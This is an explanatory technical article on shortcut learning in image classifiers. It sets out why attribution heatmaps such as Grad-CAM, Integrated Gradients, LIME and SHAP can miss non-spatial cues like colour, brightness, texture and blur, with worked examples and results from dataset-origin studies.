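# Image-classifier shortcuts that heatmaps do not show: texture, colour and global image statistics

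## What is a shortcut, and what does a heatmap tell you about one?

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, such as "horse", "car" and "aeroplane". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which developers train on many labelled pictures by adjusting millions of weights until the network's answers match the labels. People cannot tell from the weights what in a picture led to a particular answer, so researchers use attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its input features. They usually display the result as a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an image showing how much each pixel or region contributed to the output. A developer who sees that the heatmap highlights the horse and not the fence behind it tends to conclude that the classifier has learned to recognise horses.

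### Scores and shortcuts

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. From these numbers the network computes a score for every class. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that picture $x$ receives for class $c$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c(x)=\frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{S_j(x)}}$$

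The probability of "horse" can rise just because the score for "cow" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) therefore uses the raw score, as do several later attribution methods.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, so a classifier that relies on it fails when the cue no longer goes with the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such failures under this name, though strictly it calls the decision rule the shortcut and the cue a "shortcut feature". Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can score well by detecting grass but fail on a cow at the beach. A pneumonia classifier did well on chest X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and much worse on scans from new ones, because it had learned to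 recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place in the picture, and to base its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

Ordinary testing misses shortcuts because developers normally split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental link between cue and label holds in both. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere. A rule based on shape, which a person would use, would have scored just as well on the original arrangement, as would one that counts white pixels, since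 the moons were smaller than the stars. Only pictures that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the three rules. Varying the size of the shapes would break the counting rule and leave the shape rule intact.

### How attribution methods compute a heatmap

Attribution methods try to get at the rule directly, from the classifier's response to a single picture. Four kinds are in wide use.

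The simplest takes the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes when a pixel value changes by a tiny amount. For a pixel at position $p$ with colour channels $q$ (red, green, blue), Simonyan and colleagues set the heatmap value to

$$M_p=\max_q\left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{p,q}}\right|$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. Taking the maximum keeps the largest of the three channel values and discards which channel it came from.

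Gradients have a blind spot, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the picture with a baseline $x'$, a neutral reference input such as an all-black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

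$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $i$ runs over all pixel values. In the one-variable example the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change. In general, the attributions always sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is close to zero for dark pixels, so, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out, dark pixels never show up on the map however much they matter. Black remains a standard choice; *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives it as the example of an uninformative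 reference.

Grad-CAM works one level up, on the network's internal feature maps. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the picture, and each filter $k$ produces a grid $A^k$ that records how strongly it responded at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add the grids up and keep the positive part:

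$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k\Big),\qquad w_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_p\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_p}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The networks Selvaraju and colleagues used gave a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the picture. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across.

The remaining approach changes the picture and records how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image to find which parts the classification depended on. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides the picture into superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random sets of patches, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and fits a linear model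 that predicts the output from which patches remain, giving more weight to pictures closer to the original. A patch's importance is its coefficient in the linear model. The method has changed little since then, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes the same steps of segmentation, perturbation and local regression.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players here are the regions of the picture. Let $F$ now be the set of all regions, and $f(S)$ the classifier's output when only the regions in $S$ keep their original content and a neutral filler replaces the rest. Region $i$ then receives

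$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

which is the region's average effect on the output over every order in which one could reveal the regions. Take an invented picture with two regions, a tag and a horse. The output for "horse" is 0.1 with both regions hidden, 0.7 with the tag alone, 0.3 with the horse alone and 0.8 with both. Revealing the tag first adds 0.6, revealing it second adds 0.5, so the tag receives 0.55. The horse receives the average of 0.2 and 0.1, which is 0.15. Together they account for the rise from 0.1 to 0.8. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that simply add up one contribution per region, only this division matches the model's output, gives nothing to absent regions, and never lowers a region's share when a change to the model makes the region count for more. LIME's explanations add up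 in the same way, but its usual settings do not satisfy all three conditions. The exact sum is out of reach for realistic pictures, since 50 regions have about $10^{15}$ subsets, and in practice both methods estimate from samples. LIME's default, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), is 1,000 altered pictures for 50 superpixels.

All of these methods produce one number for each pixel or region, and these numbers can be wrong even about location. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, a 2025 conference paper, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a network with the connections from the bottom of the picture permanently cut, so that a strip covering 24% of the image could not affect the output. Grad-CAM still placed about 22% of its map's total magnitude in that strip on each of two test sets. This happens because Grad-CAM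 applies a single weight $w_k$ to a whole feature map, even where the later layers ignore part of it. HiResCAM, a variant without this defect, placed nothing in the strip.

Researchers also disagree about which question a heatmap should answer. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", and both from the broader "Why dog?". They argue that the usual quality measures cover only the simplest of these questions. Their scheme sorts explanations by which alternative class they compare against and how broad the category is. It does not sort them by which property of the highlighted fur mattered, such as its colour or length.

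### The copyright tag on the horse photographs

Heatmaps have found real shortcuts. The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses. The neural network scored 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5% in average precision, a measure of how reliably a classifier ranks pictures of horses above other pictures.

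The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method. It passes the output score backwards through the model layer by layer, keeping the total constant so that the pixel values sum to the score. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted a copyright tag, a small line of text in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the competitors noticed the tags for many years.

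Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". Much of the evidence for the finding comes from these edits, because they directly test whether the tag affects the prediction, which a heatmap only suggests.

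This cue was easy to find because it occupied one small area, where the heatmap's relevance was concentrated. It was also easy to recognise. Anyone who looked at the highlighted corner saw a line of text and knew that it had nothing to do with horses.

The same study contains a shortcut that was much harder to see. The neural network accepted only square inputs, so the researchers filled out oblong pictures by repeating the pixels at the border. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network came to use the resulting smooth blue bands as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye and missed this. They found it only after shrinking the heatmaps to a common size and running a clustering program, which grouped the pictures by where the relevance fell and separated out a cluster with relevance at the borders. Changing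 how they filled the borders then had a strong effect on the network's output. The cue was in a specific part of the image, but it looked like ordinary sky, which is probably why the researchers overlooked it.

### Cues without a place of their own

Many properties that a classifier can use have no location at all, or none that identifies them. The term for these is non-spatial cues.

A colour cast is a shift of the whole picture towards one hue, as when indoor lamps turn a white wall yellowish. Brightness, or overall intensity, is the average of all the pixel values, $\bar{x}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p x_p$ for a grey picture with $N$ pixels. Such averages are global image statistics, which are numbers computed over the whole image. The white-pixel count from the star and moon drawings is also a global image statistic, and it equals $N\bar{x}$ if black is 0 and white is 1.

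Texture is the small-scale pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur, bark or woven cloth, whatever the outline of the object. A texture has a position in the picture, but it is defined by its pattern. Blur is a loss of fine detail, in effect the result of replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours. It happens when a lens is out of focus or when software shrinks a picture and enlarges it again. A noise pattern is the grain that a camera sensor, scanner or compression program leaves across the picture, often too faint for a person to notice.

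Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness varies from place to place. If a row of 240 pixels crosses a sky that fades from light to dark and back once, its brightness completes one cycle, which is a low frequency. If the row crosses a picket fence whose boards and gaps are each two pixels wide, it completes 60 cycles. If every second pixel is dark, it completes 120, the most a row of this length can hold. Any row is a sum of waves of different frequencies and strengths, and a whole picture is a sum of such waves running in every direction. The Fourier transform finds the strengths, and the energy in a frequency band is the sum of their squares over that band. Fine texture and noise add energy at high frequencies, and blur removes it. Smooth shading is at low frequencies, and the average brightness is the component with no cycles.

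Any of these can become a shortcut the same way the copyright tag did. Suppose one photographer took all the owl pictures in a bird collection at dusk with an old camera. The owl pictures are then darker, bluer and grainier than the others, and a network can separate owls from gulls without any information about beaks or wings. There is good reason to think that networks do pick up such cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which the standard networks of the time classified as an elephant. They also cite work on predictive high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to humans.

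Doubts about whether heatmaps can reveal such reliance date back to the original LIME paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". *LIMEcraft* (2021), a version of LIME that lets users draw the regions by hand, lists among LIME's weaknesses that it gives little understanding of which image features mattered most. It uses the colour of a car as an example of something a developer has to check separately. Sepia covers the whole picture and paint covers the whole car, but a heatmap will still assign numbers to the pixels. The open questions are what those numbers look like when such a cue drives the prediction, and what kind of analysis would show the cue itself.

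## Why can a heatmap miss the property the model uses?

A model small enough to work out by hand shows what the numbers look like when a non-spatial cue drives the prediction. Take an invented grey picture of four pixels, two by two, with black as 0 and white as 1. The top row is a bright object with values 0.9 and 0.9, and the bottom row is a dark background with values 0.1 and 0.1. The model's score is the mean brightness of the whole picture:

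$$F(x)=\frac{x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4}{4}=0.5$$

The rule does not involve an object at all. Shuffle the four pixels and the score is still 0.5.

Raising any pixel by a tiny amount raises the score by a quarter of that amount, so the gradient is 0.25 for every pixel. It stays 0.25 along the path from the baseline to the picture, so Integrated Gradients gives pixel $i$ the value $0.25\,(x_i-x'_i)$, which depends on the pixel's baseline value $x'_i$.

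| Heatmap | Object, left | Object, right | Background, left | Background, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients, mid-grey baseline (0.5) | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | −0.025 | −0.025 | −0.225 | −0.225 |

The black baseline puts 90% of the importance on the object, so a developer would probably conclude that the model recognises it. With the mid-grey baseline, the object seems to count for the prediction and the background against it. The white baseline puts 90% of the importance on the background, which looks like a background shortcut. SHAP gives the same numbers as Integrated Gradients here if it fills in removed pixels with the baseline colour, because the score is a plain sum. All the maps are computed correctly, but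 nobody could tell from any one of them that the model uses mean brightness.

The usual quality check would not detect the problem either. Elisha and colleagues describe this check, which blacks out the pixels with the highest map values, in steps from 10% to 90% of the picture, and records how the class probability changes. Blacking out an object pixel lowers the brightness score by 0.225, compared with 0.025 for a background pixel, so the black-baseline map ranks the pixels perfectly and passes. The check correctly confirms that the object's pixels contribute most to the score, but it does not test whether the model recognises the object.

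### Two rules with the same map

Even when a model responds to one particular object, the map does not show what the model computes from the object's pixels. Let $a$ and $b$ be two pixels on the object's surface, both 0.9. One model computes the average $(a+b)/2$. Another computes $\sqrt{ab}$, a crude pattern detector that is high only if both pixels are bright. Both give a score of 0.9. In both, the gradient is 0.5 for each pixel, and Integrated Gradients and SHAP with a black baseline give each pixel 0.45. The difference appears when one pixel is made black, which lowers the average to 0.45 and the pattern detector's score to 0. Even so, maps made by covering one pixel at a time look the same for both models after scaling to a common colour range, because the two pixels are equally important within each model.

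The same ambiguity arises between the shape and texture of a real object. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, give the example of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlights the bird's head, mainly its black eye and a red stripe, but does not show whether the network used the colour of these parts, their shape or both. They add that heatmaps for this kind of classifier almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species, so the highlighted location hardly helps to tell species apart.

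*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example in which one photograph of a dog produces nearly the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Rudin argues that this happens often, because such maps tend to highlight edges, and that researchers hide the problem when they show only the map for the correct class. A 2018 test described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) supports the point about edges. Many methods produced nearly identical maps after the experimenters had reset the network's weights to random values or trained it on shuffled labels, and in many cases an ordinary edge detector, which has no access to the network, gave very similar pictures. Grad-CAM passed those checks, so this argument does not apply equally to every method.

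Some researchers have tried to infer the property from the shape of the highlighted area. *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture* (2020) compares a network trained on ordinary photographs with one also trained on pictures with weakened texture. The second network's Grad-CAM maps covered a wider area and included the outlines of objects. The paper interprets these maps as a sign that the network relies more on overall shape, and the ordinary network's narrower maps as a sign that it relies on texture. That may be true of these networks, but the maps are weak evidence for it, because a network that uses fur texture would highlight the whole of a furry animal, and one that uses the outline of a beak would highlight one small spot.

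*Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022) uses Grad-CAM only to cut out the important object, then passes the cut-out to three separate feature extractors for shape, texture and colour. The paper acknowledges that the cut-out can be wrong, for instance when the network treats water as the most important part of a boat picture.

### Colour disappears when the channels are combined

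Pixel-level attribution methods produce three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap displays only one. Software commonly adds the three together or, as in Simonyan and colleagues' method, keeps the largest absolute value. Suppose a pixel has red at 0.8 and green and blue at 0.2. A model that scores redness as red minus green gives it 0.6, and so does a model that scores brightness as half the sum of the channels. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the red, green and blue channels 0.8, −0.2 and 0 for the redness model, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the brightness model. Both sets add up to 0.6, so a heatmap that sums the channels shows the same value for both models.

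Taking absolute values also discards the gradient's sign. If a model scores redness as red minus green, its gradient is +1 for red and −1 for green. A model that scores greenness as green minus red has the opposite signs. Keeping the largest absolute value gives 1 in both cases, so two models with opposite rules have the same map. Adding the signed gradients is worse, because they cancel and the pixel appears irrelevant even though its colour determines the score.

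Keeping three separate maps would prevent these losses and show a developer that red counts for the class and green against it. The developer would still have to work out that the property is a colour, and whether it is the colour of the object or a cast over the whole picture.

### Covering a patch barely changes a global statistic

Occlusion methods depend on a single patch noticeably changing the model's output. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) blacked out squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, covering 0.02%, 0.6% and 8.4% of the picture. In an evenly lit picture, blacking out the largest square lowers the mean brightness by 8.4%, while blacking out the smallest has practically no effect on it.

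Suppose a classifier separates dusk photographs of owls from daylight photographs of gulls by brightness alone, and calls everything with a mean below 0.45 an owl. A gull picture with a mean of 0.6 drops to about 0.55 under the largest square and stays a gull. An owl picture with a mean of 0.3 gets darker and stays an owl. No single square changes the answer, in any position. The map still will not look empty, because software usually stretches the values to fill the colour scale, as Re Depaolini and Hasson did for display. Small differences, such as the slightly larger effect of covering a bright cloud, then appear in strong colours.

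LIME covers many regions at once, but its filler can preserve the cue. Re Depaolini and Hasson filled the hidden regions with the picture's average colour, which is a common choice. Suppose that region $k$ occupies a share $a_k$ of the picture and has mean brightness $m_k$, and that the whole picture has mean $m$. Filling the region changes the picture's mean by $a_k(m-m_k)$. Over all regions these changes add up to

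$$\sum_k a_k(m-m_k)=m-m=0$$

If LIME hides the entire picture, the brightness and any colour cast stay exactly the same. LIME measures the effect of removing things, and with this filler it cannot remove the one property this classifier uses.

### A missing feature has no pixels

Some cues consist in the absence of something. A blurred picture lacks fine detail, and the detail that is missing is nowhere in the picture. A row of four pixels is enough to show the consequences. Let the model's "blur" score be 1 minus the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

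$$S(x)=1-\big[(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_2-x_3)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2\big]$$

A uniform grey row, with every pixel at 0.5, gets the highest possible score, 1. The gradient is zero at every pixel, because the differences are zero and a tiny change to one pixel barely affects their squares. Integrated Gradients is also zero everywhere for a black, grey or white baseline, because every row on the path from the baseline is uniform. LIME's map is blank too if it fills hidden pixels with the average colour, because that leaves the row unchanged.

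Blacking out single pixels does produce a map. Covering an inner pixel creates two sharp edges and lowers the score by 0.5, while covering an end pixel creates one edge and lowers it by 0.25. The map therefore highlights the middle of the row, but only because the blacked-out pixels add edges. A developer could easily mistake this for evidence of something in the centre. Later sections cover experiments that planted blur and hue in the training data of real networks, and attribution to spatial frequencies, where missing detail corresponds to particular frequencies.

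### The inference from place to property

All these maps accurately measure what they were designed to measure. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong, 2017) describes the goal as finding the part of an image most responsible for a decision. In the brightness example, the object's pixels do contribute 90% of the score compared with a black picture. The mistake is to conclude from the object's importance that the model recognises the object. Several maps together can also provide more information than one map. Somebody who computed the gradient for a hundred pictures and got 0.25 at every pixel each time could work out that the model takes an average.

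This is a good defence of the methods, and the inference is sometimes safe. It was safe for the copyright tag on the horse photographs, because the highlighted corner contained only a line of text. In other cases, the meaning of a highlighted area depends on which classes are being compared. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may be a sensible reason to call a dog a husky rather than a shih-tzu, yet irrelevant to calling it a dog rather than a cat.

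People readily infer from a highlighted region which property the model used, and they rarely notice that they are making an inference. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* gives the example of a map that highlights a cat's ears, from which people conclude that the ears matter most to the network. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* warns of a similar mistake with skin cancer. Doctors look for irregular borders when they diagnose melanoma, so a map that highlights a lesion's edge can seem clinically meaningful when it merely traces edges. The study compared such maps with dermatologists' judgement, but it could not measure whether the methods and the experts relied on the same features. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* calls the effect an "illusion of interpretability" and describes it as most dangerous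 when the map agrees with what the doctor expects.

Two user studies suggest that this is a practical problem. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 crowd workers viewed heatmaps of captioned pictures and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The maps conveyed which was more important in only 52% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The picture and caption occupy separate places, so this should have been an easy case for a heatmap. However, each worker saw maps for only one model, and crowd workers are not developers.

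*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that participants who saw heatmaps mentioned the highlighted features more often. The paper suggests that the maps may lead people to give too little weight to important attributes that are not highlighted, and recommends adding a global measure of how much a feature affects the prediction. That measure would help with brightness or blur, but only if someone had chosen to test those features.

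### Adding "what" to "where"

Achtibat and colleagues try to supply the missing half of the answer with Concept Relevance Propagation. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the heatmaps of the horse photographs. At each step back from the output, a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. If neuron $j$ holds relevance $R_j$, and input $i$ supplied the part $z_{ij}$ of its total input $z_j$, then input $i$ receives a proportional share:

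$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The sum on the right is where the information gets lost, since relevance that arrives through a fur detector and relevance that arrives through an eye detector end up in the same pixel total. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps them apart. It selects a set $\theta$ of channels in a hidden layer (a channel is the output of one learned filter), sets the relevance of all the other channels in that layer to zero, and continues backwards as before:

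$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\mathbf{1}[j\in\theta]\,R_j$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[j\in\theta]$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 otherwise. Suppose a "dog" score of 0.9 reaches the layer as 0.6 in a fur channel and 0.3 in an eye channel. The method then produces a fur map that sums to 0.6 and an eye map that sums to 0.3, and adding the two maps gives the ordinary heatmap. Selecting a channel takes at most one backward pass, and the software can rank the channels by their totals, so a person doesn't have to choose them.

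Channels are not labelled, so the method also needs a way to find out what each one detects. Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of images for those in which the channel contributed most to a prediction, and crop them to the relevant part. It is more common to pick the images that activate the channel most strongly, but a channel can activate strongly without contributing to the prediction. For example, one of their channels responds to the buttons in pictures of remote controls but contributes nothing to the answer "remote control", although it is highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

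For the Northern Flicker, the method separated a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head from two "dots" channels on the body. The dotted texture mattered most for this prediction, although the ordinary heatmap had highlighted the head. The "red spot" channel was also relevant at a red stripe in the tail feathers.

A person still has to interpret the examples, and Achtibat and colleagues say that they chose the names by their own "subjective understanding". The example images for the red channel are all red, so colour is a reasonable guess, but only a test with altered pictures could settle whether the channel would also respond to a red square or a round orange spot. Another channel, in a different network, detects thin white strokes. The network uses it for watermarks on pictures of safes, whistles, mops and can openers, which is a shortcut, and also for a puma's whiskers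 and a spider's web, which is legitimate, so the channel's name depends on the class. Achtibat and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels. A related group of methods justifies a prediction by showing similar patches from training images, and *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* objects that such examples may be too coarse to reveal the specific concept. The objection seems to apply here too, especially to a global cue. If the example images for a channel were all slightly dark or grainy, a viewer might well think it was a coincidence.

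Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on people, using a planted cue. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture, and asked crowd workers whether the border affected the prediction. They tested each method on a separate group of 25 people.

| Explanation shown | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
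| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. With Grad-CAM, people wrongly blamed the border almost half the time. The Integrated Gradients group did no better than chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%. The new method clearly helped, though its users found its explanations the least clear. However, the conditions were favourable because a border is visible and in a fixed place. The participants also knew in advance what to look for, which Achtibat and colleagues list as a limitation. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether people can find an unknown cue, or one with no specific location.

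### Stable maps from a model that tracks image quality

Re Depaolini and Hasson report a case where heatmaps did not reveal a broad property. They used AI-generated pictures that people had rated separately for quality and for authenticity, meaning how natural the picture looked. The two ratings correlated at 0.84. They took six pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small add-on for each to predict the authenticity rating. Predictions from the two VGG networks, an older convolutional design, correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.54 and 0.56, about as well as those from some of the other networks.

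A partial correlation then measured how much of the agreement between predicted and actual authenticity remained after subtracting what quality explains in each. It was close to zero for the VGG networks (0.01 and 0.03) and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. The VGG models had learned to predict quality, which is a shortcut if the task is to judge authenticity.

Their heatmaps gave no such indication. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained each add-on ten times from different random starting points, and the Grad-CAM maps of the VGG models were almost identical each time, with a correlation of 0.99. This is partly because only the add-on changed, while the weights underneath stayed fixed. Still, a developer who treated consistent maps as a sign of a sound explanation would have trusted these. The VGG maps differed from those of the other networks, but the other networks' maps also differed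 from one another. With the occlusion method, the maps of different networks hardly correlated, except those of the two VGG networks, which correlated at 0.35. A difference between two maps therefore could not show which network had the shortcut.

Re Depaolini and Hasson also see a problem with checking the maps against people's judgements. Asking someone to mark the regions that make a picture look authentic assumes that the cues are in particular places, but a judgement about quality may not depend on any one region. The partial correlation avoided this problem by comparing whole pictures, but it could detect the shortcut only because somebody had suspected that quality might matter and collected a rating for every picture.

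## Can a model tell image collections apart without recognising what they show?

Researchers can check for hidden differences between image collections without guessing in advance what they are. In dataset-origin classification, they mix pictures from several collections, label each one with its collection's name, and train a model to predict that name. If the model beats chance on new pictures, the collections differ in some way a model can detect. This matters for shortcuts because training sets often combine several sources, and a class may be more common in one source than in another, as with the chest X-rays from different hospitals.

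In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a linear classifier to identify which of twelve then-popular object and scene recognition collections a picture came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". They used 1,000 pictures from each collection and gave the classifier only simple summaries, such as a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail or a tally of edge patterns. The best version named the right collection for 39% of new pictures, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training pictures.

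Much of the classifier's success probably came from what the images showed, since some collections had more city streets and others more single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with cut-outs of cars from five collections. The classifier still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. But the cars also differed, with more side views in one collection and many racing cars in another.

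A stricter version removes the object. According to *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), Model and Shamir did this in 2015 by using only a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each picture. If a model can identify the collection from that piece alone, it does so without recognising any object.

### How weak differences add up

It may seem odd that a blank corner could be enough, but many small differences together can identify a collection. Take two invented collections whose pictures have an average mean brightness of 120 and 130, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Within each collection, mean brightness varies between pictures along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The best rule based on brightness alone puts the threshold halfway, at 125, which is 5 levels or a quarter of a standard deviation from either average. Its accuracy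 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{5}{20}\right)=\Phi(0.25)\approx 0.60$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. A rule that is right 60% of the time is barely better than a coin toss. A viewer would not notice the difference, because pictures with a brightness of 110 or 140 are common in both collections.

Now suppose the collections differ equally weakly in 25 statistics, such as average redness, contrast and the energy in various frequency bands, and that these vary independently within each collection. Express each statistic in units of its own standard deviation, flip signs where necessary so that the second collection is always higher, and add them up. The gap between the two average totals is $25\times 0.5=12.5$. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of statistics, so it is 5. The halfway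 threshold is now 6.25 from each average, or 1.25 standard deviations, and $\Phi(1.25)\approx 0.89$. For $n$ such statistics the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(0.25\sqrt{n}\right)$$

which reaches 99% at $n=100$.

Real image statistics are correlated. If every pair of the 25 had a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the total would be $\sqrt{25+25\cdot 24\cdot 0.2}\approx 12$, and accuracy would drop to 70%. Adding more statistics of the same kind could not raise it above about 71%. High accuracy therefore needs either one strong difference or many weak ones that are largely uncorrelated.

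The independent case also shows why correcting one suspected cue can have so little effect. If a developer equalised the brightness of the two collections, the other 24 statistics would remain, and accuracy would fall only from 89.4% to 89.0%.

### Modern networks and web-scale collections

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with collections meant to be large and varied enough to represent the visual world. Their main test used YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). They trained a convolutional network on a million pictures from each. The network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections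 out of six, and accuracy was above 62% every time and above 80% in 16 cases.

People found the task hard. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4% accuracy. A network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, though a standard one has about 25 million.

To check that the procedure doesn't produce high scores by itself, Liu and He drew three random sets from YFCC alone and labelled them as if they were different collections. With up to 1,000 pictures per set, the network memorised the training labels perfectly but got only about 33% of new pictures right.

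Liu and He also tested whether the network relied on low-level traces of how each collection stores its pictures. They retrained it after damaging the training and test pictures in the same way. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with added noise and 68.4% when the pictures were shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network uses more than low-level traces. The features it learned also helped somewhat with recognising objects. A linear classifier trained on them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights.

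Liu and He applied only one kind of damage at a time, so the damage tests are weaker evidence than they look. As with the 25 statistics, a network that can no longer use colour can still use noise or sharpness, so a small drop in accuracy does not show that low-level cues are unimportant.

### Which properties carry the signature?

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, took the opposite approach, reducing every picture to one kind of information and training a new model on what was left. They used the same three collections and a shorter training run, which reached 82.0% accuracy on the original pictures.

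| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| High spatial frequencies only, in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Low spatial frequencies only, in grey | 70.4% |
| Map of object categories | 69.8% |
| One-sentence caption written by an AI model | 63.8% |
| All pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
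| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

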